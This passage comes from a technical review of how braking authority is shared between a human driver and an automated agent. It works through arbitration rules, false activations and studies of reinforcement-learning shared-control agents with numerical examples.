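The brakes follow the agent's demand from the moment the time to collision falls below a threshold. They follow the driver's demand again once the time to collision has stayed above a higher threshold for a set delay.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) describes a switch with an intermediate step. The controller predicts one or two steps ahead whether the driver's chosen acceleration would bring the time to collision below 2 seconds, or bring the car within 1.5 seconds' travel of the vehicle in front. It accepts the driver's choice if there is no hazard, issues a hint to reconsider if the risk is low, and brakes if the risk is high. The paper uses a computer model as the driver.

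The higher threshold and the delay prevent control from switching rapidly between the agent and the driver. Braking reduces the closing speed, so TTC can rise again while the obstacle is still in the way. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h, 15 m from a stationary obstacle, has a TTC of 1.08 seconds. If the agent brakes at 8 m/s², TTC falls at first, but returns to 1.08 seconds when the car is travelling at 12 km/h with 3.7 m to go. A switch with a single threshold near that value would then return the brakes to the driver. If the driver was not braking, TTC would fall again, the agent would resume braking, and the car would judder towards the obstacle.

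The last rule changes the driver's demand as little as safety allows:

B = the value closest to D that still lets the car stop in time

For a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, with a safety margin m, this gives B = max(D, v²/(2(d − m))). It differs from the larger-demand rule only in that the driver's demand D is compared with the minimum braking needed to preserve the safety margin, rather than with the agent's demand.

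Control engineers often express the safety condition as a barrier function, a number that stays positive as long as the system is safe. For braking it could be b = d − v²/(2a), where a is the hardest possible deceleration. This is the distance that would be left over after a full emergency stop. The filter lets b shrink, but no faster than in proportion to its own size, so that db/dt ≥ −k·b. For a stationary obstacle, this means that

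B ≥ a · (1 − k·b/v)

With the same car 15 m from the obstacle and a = 9.8 m/s², b is 5.2 m. If k is 1 per second, the filter immediately requires braking of at least 6.2 m/s². If k is 2 per second, it requires only 2.5 m/s² at first, so a driver braking at 3 m/s² would keep control of the brakes a little longer and the filter would have to brake harder later. By setting k, the designer therefore chooses whether "as little as safety allows" means a small early change or a large late one.

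The table shows which powers each rule grants. It leaves out the power to switch off because no arbitration rule provides it. Carmakers decide separately whether to add it.

| Rule | Who can start braking | Who can add | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger demand | Either | Either, by asking for more than the other | Neither |
| Sum | Either | Either, with any extra demand | The driver in part, by accelerating |
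| Weighted average | Either, at reduced strength | Either, in part | Either, in part |
| Switch | Whoever has the brakes | Whoever has the brakes | Whoever has the brakes |
| Least change | The driver freely, the agent up to the safe minimum | The driver freely, the agent up to the safe minimum | The driver, for anything above the safe minimum |

Of the rules here, only the weighted average and the switch can let the agent weaken the driver's braking by demanding less. If the driver makes an emergency stop at 9.8 m/s² and the agent detects no danger and demands no braking, an equal average slows the car at 4.9 m/s², which doubles the braking distance. A switch can weaken the driver's braking while the agent controls the brakes, unless the designer makes an exception for when the driver presses the pedal.

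### A real obstacle and a false activation

Two situations show how much the choice of rule matters. In both, the car is travelling at 50 km/h and the agent's braking demand is 8 m/s² because it detects an obstacle 15 m ahead. The calculations assume that the brakes respond instantly.

In one situation, the driver has seen a real obstacle but underestimates the danger and asks for only 3 m/s² of braking. In the other, the agent has mistakenly detected an obstacle, and the driver, who can see that the road is clear, is accelerating at 1 m/s².

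| Rule | Command with a real obstacle | Result | Command in the false activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 3 | Hits at 37 km/h | −1 (no braking) |
| Larger demand | 8 | Stops in 12.1 m | 8 |
| Sum | 11 (tyres manage about 9.8) | Stops in 9.8 m | 7 |
| Equal average | 5.5 | Hits at 19 km/h | 3.5 |
| Switch at a TTC of 2 s | 8 | Stops in 12.1 m | 8 |
| Least change, 1 m margin | 6.9 | Stops in 14 m | 6.9 |

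Every rule that avoids the real obstacle also brakes hard for the imaginary one. One second at 8 m/s² takes 29 km/h off the car's speed, and a driver close behind has no reason to expect it. Leaving the brakes to the driver works when the activation is false but leads to a serious crash when the obstacle is real. Averaging the two demands equally fails in both cases, because the car still hits the real obstacle, though at about half the speed, and still loses 13 km/h in one second on a clear road.

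No fixed weight λ makes the average work in both cases. The car must brake at 6.4 m/s² or more to stop before the real obstacle, which requires λ to be at least 0.69, but λ must be 0.11 or less to avoid braking in the false activation.

In the false activation, the least-change rule brakes almost as hard as the larger-demand rule, because it calculates the safe minimum from the same faulty detection. It would leave the driver's braking unchanged only if it used separate, correct information about the road. Delaying the switch from driver to agent helps a little. With the real obstacle, the agent could wait about 0.35 seconds before taking over and still stop the car in time. False detections that vanish within that time would not trigger the brakes, but longer ones still would.

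Another rule handles both situations correctly. It uses the larger demand when the driver is on the brake, and the driver's demand when the driver is on the accelerator. It works because it treats pressing the accelerator as evidence that the driver has looked and found the road clear. But the rule fails if the obstacle is real and the driver, meaning to brake, has hit the accelerator. The demands are again −1 and 8, as in the false activation, but the right command is now 8. A formula that uses only the two demands must give the same answer in these last two cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. To do better, a rule needs evidence about which party is mistaken.

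### What averaging is good for

Despite these results, averaging is a popular way to share control. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 32 blended the two inputs and 12 traded control. The largest group, 41 papers, used optimisation, which includes methods that avoid collisions while preserving as much of the human's input as possible. The survey covers surgical robots, robot arms and wheelchairs more than cars, and many of the tests were small, with a median of ten participants among studies that had more than two.

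Averaging works best when the two parties broadly agree. If both are trying to brake by the right amount and each is slightly off in its own way, their errors partly cancel, and the average is usually closer to the right amount than either demand. Averaging also smooths the handover. Suppose the agent is slowing the car at 4 m/s² and the driver takes over with a demand of 2 m/s². A switch halves the braking instantly, and everyone in the car feels the jolt. If λ instead falls steadily from 1 to 0 over two seconds, the braking eases gradually and the driver has time to notice and press harder.

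An emergency is different because one party detects an obstacle and the other does not, whereas in ordinary driving both make slightly different estimates of the same thing. The right braking is then close to one of the two demands, and a value halfway between them is too weak if the obstacle is real and too strong if it is not. Averaging also treats a driver's missing response as a demand for zero braking, although that failure to respond is the reason for having the agent. If a real obstacle is 15 m ahead, the agent requests 8 m/s² and the driver has not reacted, an equal average brakes at only 4 m/s². The car then hits the obstacle at 31 km/h.

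*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, by Zhou, Chai and colleagues, found both a benefit and a danger in shared control. In a simulator experiment with 32 drivers, an automated car either returned full control to the driver or averaged the driver's inputs equally with the automation's. The automation's inputs were recordings of an experienced driver. The car in front braked at 9.8 m/s², one second after the takeover request in the ordinary version and at the same moment as the request in the urgent version.

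In both versions, the lowest TTC during the takeover was higher, and so safer, with averaging. In the urgent version, 26 of the 32 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds. But drivers generally took longer to brake when they shared control, perhaps because they relied on the automation, and several crashed in the urgent version. Zhou and colleagues class only one driver as clearly worse off with averaging, so some of those who crashed may have come just as close to crashing without it. The driver who did worse reported a much higher mental workload and did not brake effectively, despite reacting sooner than in the full handover.

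The experiment supports averaging for a planned transfer with about a second to spare. It gives less support for a fixed average in sudden emergencies, where most drivers did better with it but the few failures were crashes. The experiment did not test false activations, so it cannot show how drivers would react if half of the brake command came from a mistaken agent.

### Evidence about who is mistaken

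A variable weight can depend on whether the driver and the automation agree. *Composite Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control of Co-Driving Vehicles* (2025) measures agreement in steering by multiplying the driver's input by the controller's and adding up the products over a short period. If both steer the same way, the total is positive and the automation's weight rises. If they steer in opposite directions, the total is negative and the driver's input dominates.

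Applied to braking, this method would shift the weight in the right direction in both situations in the table. With the real obstacle, the agent and the driver are both braking, so the agent's weight would increase. In the false activation, the agent is braking while the driver accelerates, so the driver would prevail. But the method would also favour a driver who had pressed the wrong pedal, because it measures only whether the two disagree and always resolves a disagreement in the driver's favour.

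A different approach is to assess the driver. *Safety-Critical Human-Machine Shared Driving for Vehicle Collision Avoidance based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* (2025) gives the driver two scores between 0 and 1, one for the ability to avoid a collision and one for insight into the danger. The machine's weight is

γ = max(γ_min, (1 − insight score) · (1 − ability score))

A driver who scores 0.9 on both leaves the machine a weight of 0.01, unless the minimum γ_min is higher. If this weight went into the averaging formula, both scores would have to fall to about 0.17 before the car stopped for the real obstacle. But with a minimum of 0.2, the car would brake at 0.8 m/s² in the false activation, however capable the driver. The designers kept this calculation separate from the reinforcement learning part of the system so that people can see why the weight changes. Other researchers have the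 system learn the arbitration itself, which makes it somewhat less transparent.

Scoring the driver covers only one of the two possible mistakes, since the agent may also be wrong about the road. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, include both. In their model, a computer first judges whether the traffic situation is unsafe, and if so it checks whether the driver is braking. It brakes only if it finds danger and no response. Either judgement can be wrong, and the model assumes that the two kinds of error are independent. When the danger is real and the driver has not reacted, the chance of preventing an accident is

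P(recognises the danger) × P(recognises that the driver is not braking)

A warning's chance of preventing an accident is that of automatic braking multiplied by the probability that the driver responds in time, so a warning can never do better than automatic braking. For example, suppose the computer recognises 95 percent of dangers and 99 percent of failures to brake. Automatic braking, which requires the computer to recognise both, then prevents 94 percent of the accidents that a failure to brake would cause. If 70 percent of drivers respond to a warning in time, warnings prevent 66 percent.

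On a safe road the comparison changes. The computer wrongly intervenes with probability

P(sees danger on a safe road) × P(recognises that the driver is not braking)

Both warnings and automatic braking can be triggered falsely. A false warning annoys the driver and makes them trust the system less, while false braking may cause a rear-end crash. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting for more information reduces such errors but suits automatic braking better than a warning, which has to leave the driver time to react.

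The model's driver check is quite coarse. It tests whether the driver is taking suitable action. If the car registered only whether the brake pedal was down, the driver facing the real obstacle would hit it at 37 km/h. In that situation, the check has to compare how hard the driver is braking with how hard the car needs to brake.

Drivers seem to care whether a machine acts for them or blocks what they are doing. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted a computer that braked when they had failed to. They were less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change they had begun, even though blocking prevented more accidents than a warning did. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so errors don't explain the reluctance. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine doing what they have failed to do, but dislike it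 stopping them from doing what they want. If that is right, drivers would object less to an agent that adds braking than to one that cancels their braking or ignores the accelerator.

Protection can be hard, meaning that the driver cannot override it, or soft, meaning that the steering wheel becomes stiffer but the driver can still turn it with more force. Pushing through the resistance is further evidence that the driver probably means it, although a driver in a panic may push just as hard. Whether the agent should ever have hard protection over the brakes depends on how serious and how likely each kind of mistake is.

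A person's inputs sometimes reveal a mistake. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots applied maximum thrust to climb away from the ground but forgot to retract the speed brake, which they had extended to descend. Hardly anyone would want both at once, so an automatic system could have recognised the contradiction and followed the more recent intention. Pressing both pedals hard in a car is similarly contradictory, and software can safely assume that at least one of the inputs is unintended.

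Evidence can also mislead a system, especially when the agent's own actions have affected that evidence. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, warn that an arbitration rule can adapt to faulty assistance instead of resisting it. In a car, for example, the agent might brake for no reason and startle the driver into pressing the pedals erratically. The software could then treat the driver's reaction as a sign of low ability and give the agent more authority when it should give it less. Fixing the division of authority does not solve the problem. Uzun and Yildiz cite the Boeing 737 MAX, in which fixed authority and faulty sensor data led the automation to intervene repeatedly against the pilots' wishes.

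The proposed solution is to run a model of what the pilot and aircraft would do without assistance, and use that as the reference for deciding how much assistance to allow. The system adds the pilot's command to the automation's, and the filter changes only the automation's part, by as little as possible. In simulations of an F-16 with four kinds of severely faulty assistance, this kept the limits on the pilot's workload from drifting. The pilot was also a mathematical model, so the result does not show how a real person would respond.

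The filter always has a solution because it can reduce the assistance to zero, and it assumes a well-trained pilot who can fly stably alone. Removing the assistance would suit the false activation, where the driver needs no help. With the real obstacle, it would leave the driver braking at 3 m/s² when at least 6.4 m/s² is needed.

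## Agents trained with a driver in the loop

An agent whose demand goes into an arbitration rule may have learned to brake without encountering a driver, as Chae and colleagues' agent did. Researchers have also included the driver in training, by giving the agent the driver's action or a measure of the driver's condition as an input, or by having it learn how much authority each party should have. The evidence comes from a video game, a drone, driving simulators and a test car in which the agent could only steer, so conclusions about braking require some inference.

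### Learning from what the driver does

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to assist people whose goal it could not observe. Their main test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires two side thrusters and a main engine to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player can see the flags, but the agent receives the craft's position, speed and tilt and not the location of the flags, so it can infer where to land only from the player's actions. Similarly, a driver may know things that a braking agent does not, such as that they are about to turn into a driveway or that a pedestrian at the kerb has waved them on.

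The agent uses Q-learning, like the 2017 braking agent, but its input also includes the action the person is currently requesting. Designers write one part of the reward by hand to discourage what is dangerous for any player, such as speed and tilt. The other part, which depends on the person's goal, is a large bonus for landing at the intended site and a large penalty for crashing. A person can supply this part by pressing a button at the end of each attempt.

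Instead of simply taking the action with the highest value, this agent looks for one that is good enough and as close as possible to what the person wants:

The agent chooses the action most similar to the person's from all actions a that satisfy Q(s, a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min).

Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions in the current state, and α is a tolerance between 0 and 1. If α = 0, only the best action qualifies, so the agent decides alone. If α = 1, every action qualifies, so the person decides alone.

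To see what the rule would do with brakes, suppose that a car is approaching an obstacle and the agent has these invented values for the four braking levels of the 2017 agent:

| Deceleration | Value | Value above the worst action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | −60 | 0 |
| 2.9 m/s² | −20 | 40 |
| 5.9 m/s² | −8 | 52 |
| 9.8 m/s² | −10 | 50 |

With α = 0.2, an action needs a value of at least 0.8 × 52 = 41.6 in the last column. A driver who asks for 2.9 m/s² therefore gets 5.9, the nearest level that meets this threshold. With α = 0.3, the threshold drops to 36.4, and the driver gets the requested 2.9. A driver who asks for 9.8 gets it at either setting, although 5.9 has a slightly higher value. The rule resembles the least-change rule, but it uses learned values instead of a hand-written safe minimum.

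The rule can be too strict when little is at stake, because its threshold depends on the gap between the best and worst actions. On an empty road, the four values might be −1.0, −1.3, −1.6 and −2.0. With α = 0.2, gentle braking scores 0.7, below the required 0.8, so the agent would cancel the driver's braking to avoid a loss of 0.3 points. Near the obstacle, the same tolerance accepts a loss of up to 10.4 points. An absolute limit on the loss would remove this inconsistency. Training might also reduce it, since the driver's request is part of the input. If the training includes drivers who usually have a reason to brake on an apparently empty road, and the reward reflects those reasons, the value of braking should rise when the driver requests it.

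If the driver has not reacted at all, an agent with α = 0.3 would brake at only 2.9 m/s², the qualifying level closest to zero. Reddy and colleagues avoided this by setting α to 0 whenever the person was pressing nothing, so the agent took its best action. They also gave players an extra key for deliberately doing nothing. A car has no such control, and a driver with both feet off the pedals may be coasting on purpose or may not have seen the obstacle.

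There are two reasons for the agent to stay close to the person's action. First, people control a machine by watching how it responds, and their inputs get worse if the agent keeps ignoring them. Second, deference helps early in training. According to Reddy (2018), in an article also titled *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, a large α lets the team start at about the person's own level, when an untrained agent alone would act at random. On a road, a deferential agent would be unhelpful at first, but it would not brake for no reason.

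### How well it worked with simulated pilots and people

Reddy and colleagues first paired the agent with simulated pilots, which were competent programs with a built-in fault. A slow pilot, which repeated its previous action 85 percent of the time, landed correctly in 15 percent of attempts on its own and crashed in 75 percent. With the agent, it landed correctly in 29 percent and crashed in 19 percent. The agent also raised the success rate of an error-prone pilot, which chose its action at random 30 percent of the time, from 15 to 24 percent and cut its crash rate from 70 to 16 percent. Without a pilot, the agent could keep the craft stable and crashed in only 16 percent of attempts, but it landed correctly in only 3 percent because it needed the pilot's input to find the landing site.

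Twelve people then played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the agent at α = 0.6. The usual game was too hard for people, so Reddy and colleagues gave the craft sturdier legs. They first trained the agent without a player, then adjusted it using each person's play. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the agent. The differences were far larger than chance would explain (F(1,11) = 165 for successes and 260 for crashes, both p < 0.0001). Participants valued the help in avoiding crashes, but found the agent somewhat inconsistent and too aggressive in steadying the craft, which slowed the descent.

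The teams also crashed significantly more often than the agent did alone, as a result of letting people pursue a goal that the agent had no information about. This trade-off would be harder to accept in a car, where a collision usually matters much more than stopping in the wrong place.

A further test used a real drone. Four people each flew it 20 times alone and 20 times with the agent, trying to land on a pad with the camera facing a particular object, such as a red chair. The agent knew where the pad was but not which object to face. Again, people succeeded more often and crashed less often with the agent than alone (F(1,3) = 44 for successes and 62 for crashes, both p < 0.01), although Reddy and colleagues call the evidence from four people mainly anecdotal.

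The drone experiment did not really test the selection rule. Reddy and colleagues set α to 1 whenever the person pressed a key and to 0 otherwise, so the agent carried out every command, however low its value, and acted on its own only between commands. The case for overruling people based on learned values therefore rests on the game, where a crash has no real consequences.

### Drowsiness as part of the state

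Pedal movements do not always show whether a driver is fit to drive. In *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues (2026) gave a braking agent a drowsiness signal. The agent's state consists of the car's speed, the current action, the distance to the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's relative speed, and a 1 or 0 for whether the driver is drowsy. The agent can brake at 100, 70, 40 or 20 percent pressure, coast, or apply full throttle.

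The reward penalises collisions, abrupt changes in brake pressure and gaps shorter than two seconds' travel (or 5 m at low speeds). It is higher for smooth braking and for gaps that exceed that minimum by up to 10 m. The agent learned in the CARLA simulator, following a single vehicle for 30 seconds at a time. It used a deep Q-network in which one network selects the next action and another estimates its value, which reduces overestimates. The agent also estimates the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action.

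Whenever the drowsiness signal is on, the simulation delays the agent's action by 0.5 seconds. Hafidi and colleagues chose the lowest value from a study in which drowsy reaction times ranged from 0.5 seconds to 20 minutes.

In the final test, 999 of 1,000 simulated episodes ran their full 30 seconds. Since only a collision ends an episode early, the other presumably ended in a crash. The car was closer than the safe distance for a total of 0.9 seconds out of 30,000, always while the drowsiness delay was active. The abstract gives a success rate of 99.99 percent, but 999 out of 1,000 is 99.9 percent. The higher figure is closer to the share of time the car spent at a safe distance, 99.997 percent. With one failure in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate in this simulation could be as high as about 0.5 percent.

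The delay barely changed the average gap, which was 22.89 m with the delay and 22.90 m without it. The agent compensated by braking slightly harder, averaging 28 percent pressure instead of 25 percent, and its accelerating phases lasted about a quarter longer.

Hafidi and colleagues delay the agent's own commands to represent a drowsy driver's slow reactions, although their model contains no driver's pedal. The agent therefore learned to control a car that sometimes responds half a second late, and to use a signal that indicates when. That skill is useful, much like coping with slow hydraulics, but a real driver's drowsiness does not slow the agent's hardware. If engineers built the delay into a car, it would travel another 6.9 m at 50 km/h before braking, when the driver is least able to help. Without the delay, the agent would compensate for a lag that no longer existed.

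In the current simulation the driver never brakes, so the agent gets no reward for leaving braking to the driver. To represent the driver, a simulation would need to delay the driver's braking demand and then combine it with the agent's through an arbitration rule. The agent could then learn to wait longer when the driver is alert, and to start braking earlier and more gently when the driver is drowsy.

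### How far to trust a drowsiness alarm

The drowsiness signal comes from a separate neural network that analyses how the intervals between heartbeats vary over two minutes. A chest band records the heart's electrical activity. Hafidi and colleagues trained the network on existing recordings of ten volunteers, who had slept too little the night before and then drove a simulator in the dark for two hours on each of two days. The volunteers pressed a button whenever they felt drowsy.

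In the final test, the detector found 69 of 79 drowsy windows and wrongly flagged 2 of 79 alert ones. On those figures 97 percent of its alarms were right. But the test contained equal numbers of drowsy and alert windows, and drivers are alert most of the time. If a share p of all windows are drowsy, the share of alarms that are right is

0.873p / (0.873p + 0.025(1 − p))

where 0.873 is 69/79 and 0.025 is 2/79. Suppose that 2 percent of windows are drowsy. Out of 10,000 windows, 200 are then drowsy and the detector flags about 175 of them. It also flags about 248 of the 9,800 alert ones. Only 175 of 423 alarms, or 41 percent, are right.

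| Share of windows that are drowsy | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% (as in the test) | 97% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 2% | 41% |
| 0.5% | 15% |

The 41 percent is uncertain because it depends heavily on just two false alarms in 79 alert windows. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 9 percent, which puts the share of correct alarms between about 85 and 17 percent. At the measured rate, a driver who stayed alert would set off a false alarm about every 80 minutes.

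The harm from a false alarm depends on which part of authority the alarm changes. If an alarm makes the agent start braking a little earlier, a false one causes some unnecessary gentle braking for an alert driver. If it removes the driver's power to cancel, the driver who loses that power is alert in 59 percent of cases and may be trying to stop a false activation. An alarm this weak can justify warning the driver or starting to brake earlier, but not removing the driver's power to cancel.

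The detector's errors probably repeat, because a driver whose normal heartbeat resembles a drowsy one will trigger it repeatedly. Waiting for two alarms in a row would therefore help less than if the errors were independent. With independent errors, about 96 percent of double alarms would be right, but the detector would find only 76 percent of drowsy spells, and only after four minutes. A different kind of evidence, such as drooping eyelids or no response to a warning, would add more than a second reading of the same heartbeat. Hafidi and colleagues also warn that a two-minute window may miss brief lapses, and a driver who nods off for three seconds at 50 km/h travels over 40 m.

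### Stepping in before a collision becomes unavoidable

An agent can also decide when to intervene based on whether the car can still avoid a collision. *Reachability-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance in Human-Machine Shared Control* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) bases its agent on the set of states from which every possible manoeuvre ends in a collision. The agent is meant to keep the car out of this set while interfering with the driver as little as possible.

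To find the set, they use a number h that is positive if the car is touching the obstacle and negative if it is clear. Each way of controlling the car from a state x has a worst moment, when h is highest. The value of the state is the least bad of these worst moments:

V(x) = min over manoeuvres (max over time of h)

If V is negative, at least one manoeuvre avoids the obstacle, and if V is positive, none does. For a car that can only brake in a straight line, setting h to minus the distance to the obstacle gives V = v²/(2a) − d. At 50 km/h with full braking at 9.8 m/s², V is −5.2 when the obstacle is 15 m away and +0.8 when it is 9 m away. V is the barrier function b of the least-change rule with its sign reversed.

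Steering makes the calculation much harder. Zhao and colleagues describe the car by six numbers: two for its position, one for its heading, two for its forward and sideways speeds, and one for how fast it is turning. A table with 50 values for each would need over 15 billion entries. They trained a neural network to estimate V instead, with an update that resembles Q-learning:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − γ) · h(x) + γ · max{h(x), V(x′)}

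Here u is the action, x′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor close to 1. Ordinary Q-learning adds up rewards, but this version keeps the worst future safety value. Suppose the car is 5 m from the obstacle, so h = −5, but even the best action leads to a state with V = 0.8. With γ = 0.99, the new target is 0.01 × (−5) + 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.74, so the value reflects the danger before the car reaches the obstacle.

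Four drivers made more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a real car, and data augmentation expanded this data to 31 million samples, about a third of them from collisions. The network's judgement of which states make a crash unavoidable is therefore only an estimate based on what four people managed to do. A skilled driver might escape from some of those states, and an ordinary driver on a wetter road might crash from states that the network classifies as safe.

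### A simulated driver and an agent that steers

The agent then trained for 6,000 episodes with a simulated driver based on the same recordings. This driver steers around an ellipse somewhat larger than the obstacle and then aims for a point further along the original path. A reaction delay, a muscle lag and random noise make the steering imperfect. The driver's insight into the danger varied at random between 0.2 and 0.9 during training, so that the agent encountered simulated drivers who had noticed the obstacle to different degrees.

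The model's braking is cruder. The simulated driver aims for a target speed that is proportional to insight until V rises above −3, when it drops to zero. Taken literally, the formula makes a driver with little insight slow down more, though one would expect someone who has barely noticed the obstacle to slow down less. This matters less than it might because Zhao and colleagues had the agent control only the steering and left braking and acceleration to the driver.

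The final steering angle is a weighted average of the driver's angle and the agent's. A hand-written formula of the kind described earlier sets the weight from scores for the driver's ability and insight, so the agent learns only how to steer within this division of authority. Its reward penalises closeness to the hopeless states, disagreement with the driver and abrupt steering.

In simulation, Zhao and colleagues compared their agent with two others trained by the same algorithm. One received only data on the vehicle's state and the obstacle, and the other also received a map of the risk around the obstacle.

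| Agent | Collisions avoided, insight 0.3 | Steering disagreement, insight 0.3 | Steering disagreement, insight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state only | 83.7% | 71.8% | 24.1% |
| Risk map | 89.2% | 74.9% | 26.3% |
| Reachability | 93.4% | 74.6% | 17.9% |

With an insight of 0.7, all three agents avoided every collision, but the reachability agent disagreed less with the driver. With an insight of 0.3, it prevented more collisions than the others but disagreed with the driver about as much as they did. That is reasonable, since a driver who has hardly noticed the obstacle is steering the wrong way. The agent still failed in 6.6 percent of cases. Zhao and colleagues call avoiding the hopeless states a hard constraint, but in training they enforce it with a large penalty, which discourages failure without ruling it out.

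The agent then steered a full-size electric car together with real drivers on a closed road. At 12.5 m/s (45 km/h), an elliptical obstacle 16 m long and 10 m wide appeared 15 m ahead. The car avoided it with a smaller detour than under the risk-map method and travelled 4.5 m further in the same six seconds. In a harder test, the agent stepped in only when V reached −1. Two drivers avoided the obstacle with the reachability agent, but one of them had a slight side-scrape with the risk-map method.

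There were very few runs. In the main comparison, the driver's inputs for the risk-map method came from a lookup table of what the driver had done with the reachability agent, so the driver could not react to the risk-map method, which did worse.

In the main test, the agent could also have avoided the obstacle by braking at once, because a car at 45 km/h can stop in 10.6 m even on the poorest grip that Zhao and colleagues list. A person who took a second to react would have travelled 12.5 m before braking, leaving too little room to stop. The advantage of steering was that the driver could continue along the road.

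Applying the same idea to brakes requires a different set of hopeless states. Suppose a car must move 2 m sideways to clear an obstacle. If its tyres allow 7 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the move takes about 0.76 seconds. At 100 km/h the car travels 21 m in that time, but it needs 39 m to stop under full braking. Between 39 and 21 m from the obstacle, it can avoid the collision only by steering. If a braking agent waited until no manoeuvre could prevent the collision, it would brake too late to stop the car in time. Designers would have to calculate the hopeless states from the controls the agent has, and estimate separately how likely the driver is to steer.

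### Learning who should be in control

*Enhancing Driver-Automation Interaction Using RL-Based Shared Control* (Koritala, Defoort and colleagues, 2025) had the agent learn the weight instead of using a hand-written formula. It used a successor to the algorithm in Dubey and colleagues' braking agent, with two value networks instead of one to limit overestimates. In simulations, the car stayed closer to the centre of its path, held its heading better and made fewer abrupt steering movements. These results are for lane keeping, where the driver and the automation mostly have the same goal.

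For braking, a learned weight, unlike a fixed one, could be high for a real obstacle and near zero for a false detection. But the agent's sensors report an obstacle in both cases, so the network can distinguish them only from the driver's pedal inputs or a separate sensor. The network also needs false detections in its training simulation to learn that a driver who accelerates towards a reported obstacle may be right.

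A study from Delft shows that learning can fall short even on a small version of the problem. Bakos's bachelor's paper, *Optimizing driving entity switching of semi-automated vehicles under automation degradation*, simulates a car that either a person or an automated system drives. A separate program, the mediator, decides who should be in control. At each step it can do nothing, suggest a change to either driver, enforce one, or stop the car at the roadside. It is given how long the person and the system will each remain fit to drive. Each step with an unfit driver in control carries a 10 percent chance of an accident.

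Bakos compared a hand-written decision tree with two versions of a deep Q-network, over 5,000 episodes each.

| Mediator | Episodes with an accident | Handovers to the person that had their approval | Emergency stops that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Deep Q-network with extensions | 2.6% | 58% | 57% |
| Basic deep Q-network | 17.9% | 22% | 81% |

The better of the learned mediators had twice as many accidents as the tree and completed only 0.08 percent of its journeys, compared with 17.6 percent for the tree. Nearly all of its other journeys must have ended in an emergency stop, so it limited accidents largely by stopping the car. It also forced control on people who had not agreed to take it.

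Bakos tried more than 200 combinations of reward and training settings. In the paper's conclusion, Bakos blames the results on having written the reward by intuition. But the tree also earned more reward than the learned mediators, so a policy with a higher reward existed and the algorithm failed to find it. The tree did have an advantage, because its author knew exactly how the simulation worked and every measurement was accurate. Bakos expects the tree to fail badly with noisy sensors, where a well-trained network might cope, but did not test this.

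Hand-written rules can be safer and easier to check for a problem with about a dozen clear-cut inputs. Learning is more useful for tasks where nobody can write down the right answer, such as judging from a pattern of pedal movements whether a driver has understood the situation.

### Simulated drivers and real ones

The person in Bakos's simulation accepts 80 percent of the mediator's suggestions, rejects 10 percent and ignores 10 percent. The simulated person never takes over unasked, whereas real drivers do, often because the automation has just done something alarming. Training the mediator with this simulated person therefore leaves out the conflicts that matter most.

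Researchers use simulated people because agents need more practice than real people can provide. Reddy calls this a major weakness of the method. Training in a simulator first reduces the burden on real people, but it is hard to build realistic simulators and to design rewards that suit every user.

What the agent learns can depend on which simulated person it trains with. Reddy and colleagues trained their Lunar Lander agent with one kind of pilot and tested it with others. Besides the slow and error-prone pilots, they used a signalling pilot, which fires the side thrusters towards the landing site but never uses the main engine. The table gives the percentage of successful landings in 100 attempts, so differences of less than about 13 points may be due to chance.

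| Agent trained with | Tested with signalling pilot | Tested with slow pilot | Tested with error-prone pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Signalling pilot | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Slow pilot | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Error-prone pilot | 10% | 38% | 21% |

An agent trained with the slow pilot never landed successfully with the signalling one. Reddy and colleagues point out that an agent trained without any pilot helped the slow pilot as much as one trained with him, which suggests that much of the training can be done without people. The table supports this only for the slow pilot. With the error-prone pilot, the agent trained alone succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 21 to 23 percent for agents trained with any of the pilots. If these results carry over to cars, an agent trained with drivers who brake late may do well with other late brakers but badly with someone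 who brakes too weakly or presses the wrong pedal.

Testing has the same limitation. *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a system that chooses between a driver's plan and an automated one, achieved perfect recall with a deliberately imperfect mock human, missing none of the cases it was supposed to catch. Such a result covers only the mistakes the designers thought to include.

One remedy is to build the simulated person from recordings. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) calls the choice of simulated operator a central design challenge for agents that assist people. The paper's simulated operator finds the recorded situations most similar to the current one and bases its actions on what people did in them, which keeps it close to real behaviour. An agent trained with this operator also worked on real robots doing delicate handling tasks. The drawback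 for braking is that recordings contain few emergencies, so the method has few similar cases to draw on when one occurs.

Another approach is to model how drivers think. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a simulated driver with limited mental capacity. While a real person drives, the software tracks many possible settings of those limits and favours those that best explain the person's actions. In a study of 41 people that combined a vehicle with a simulation, the model predicted more of the dangerous takeovers than models that did not adapt, and predicted them earlier. Its estimates of the drivers' mental state also agreed with measurements of their eye movements. This is the strongest evidence here that a simulated driver can resemble a real one, at least in the first seconds after a handover.

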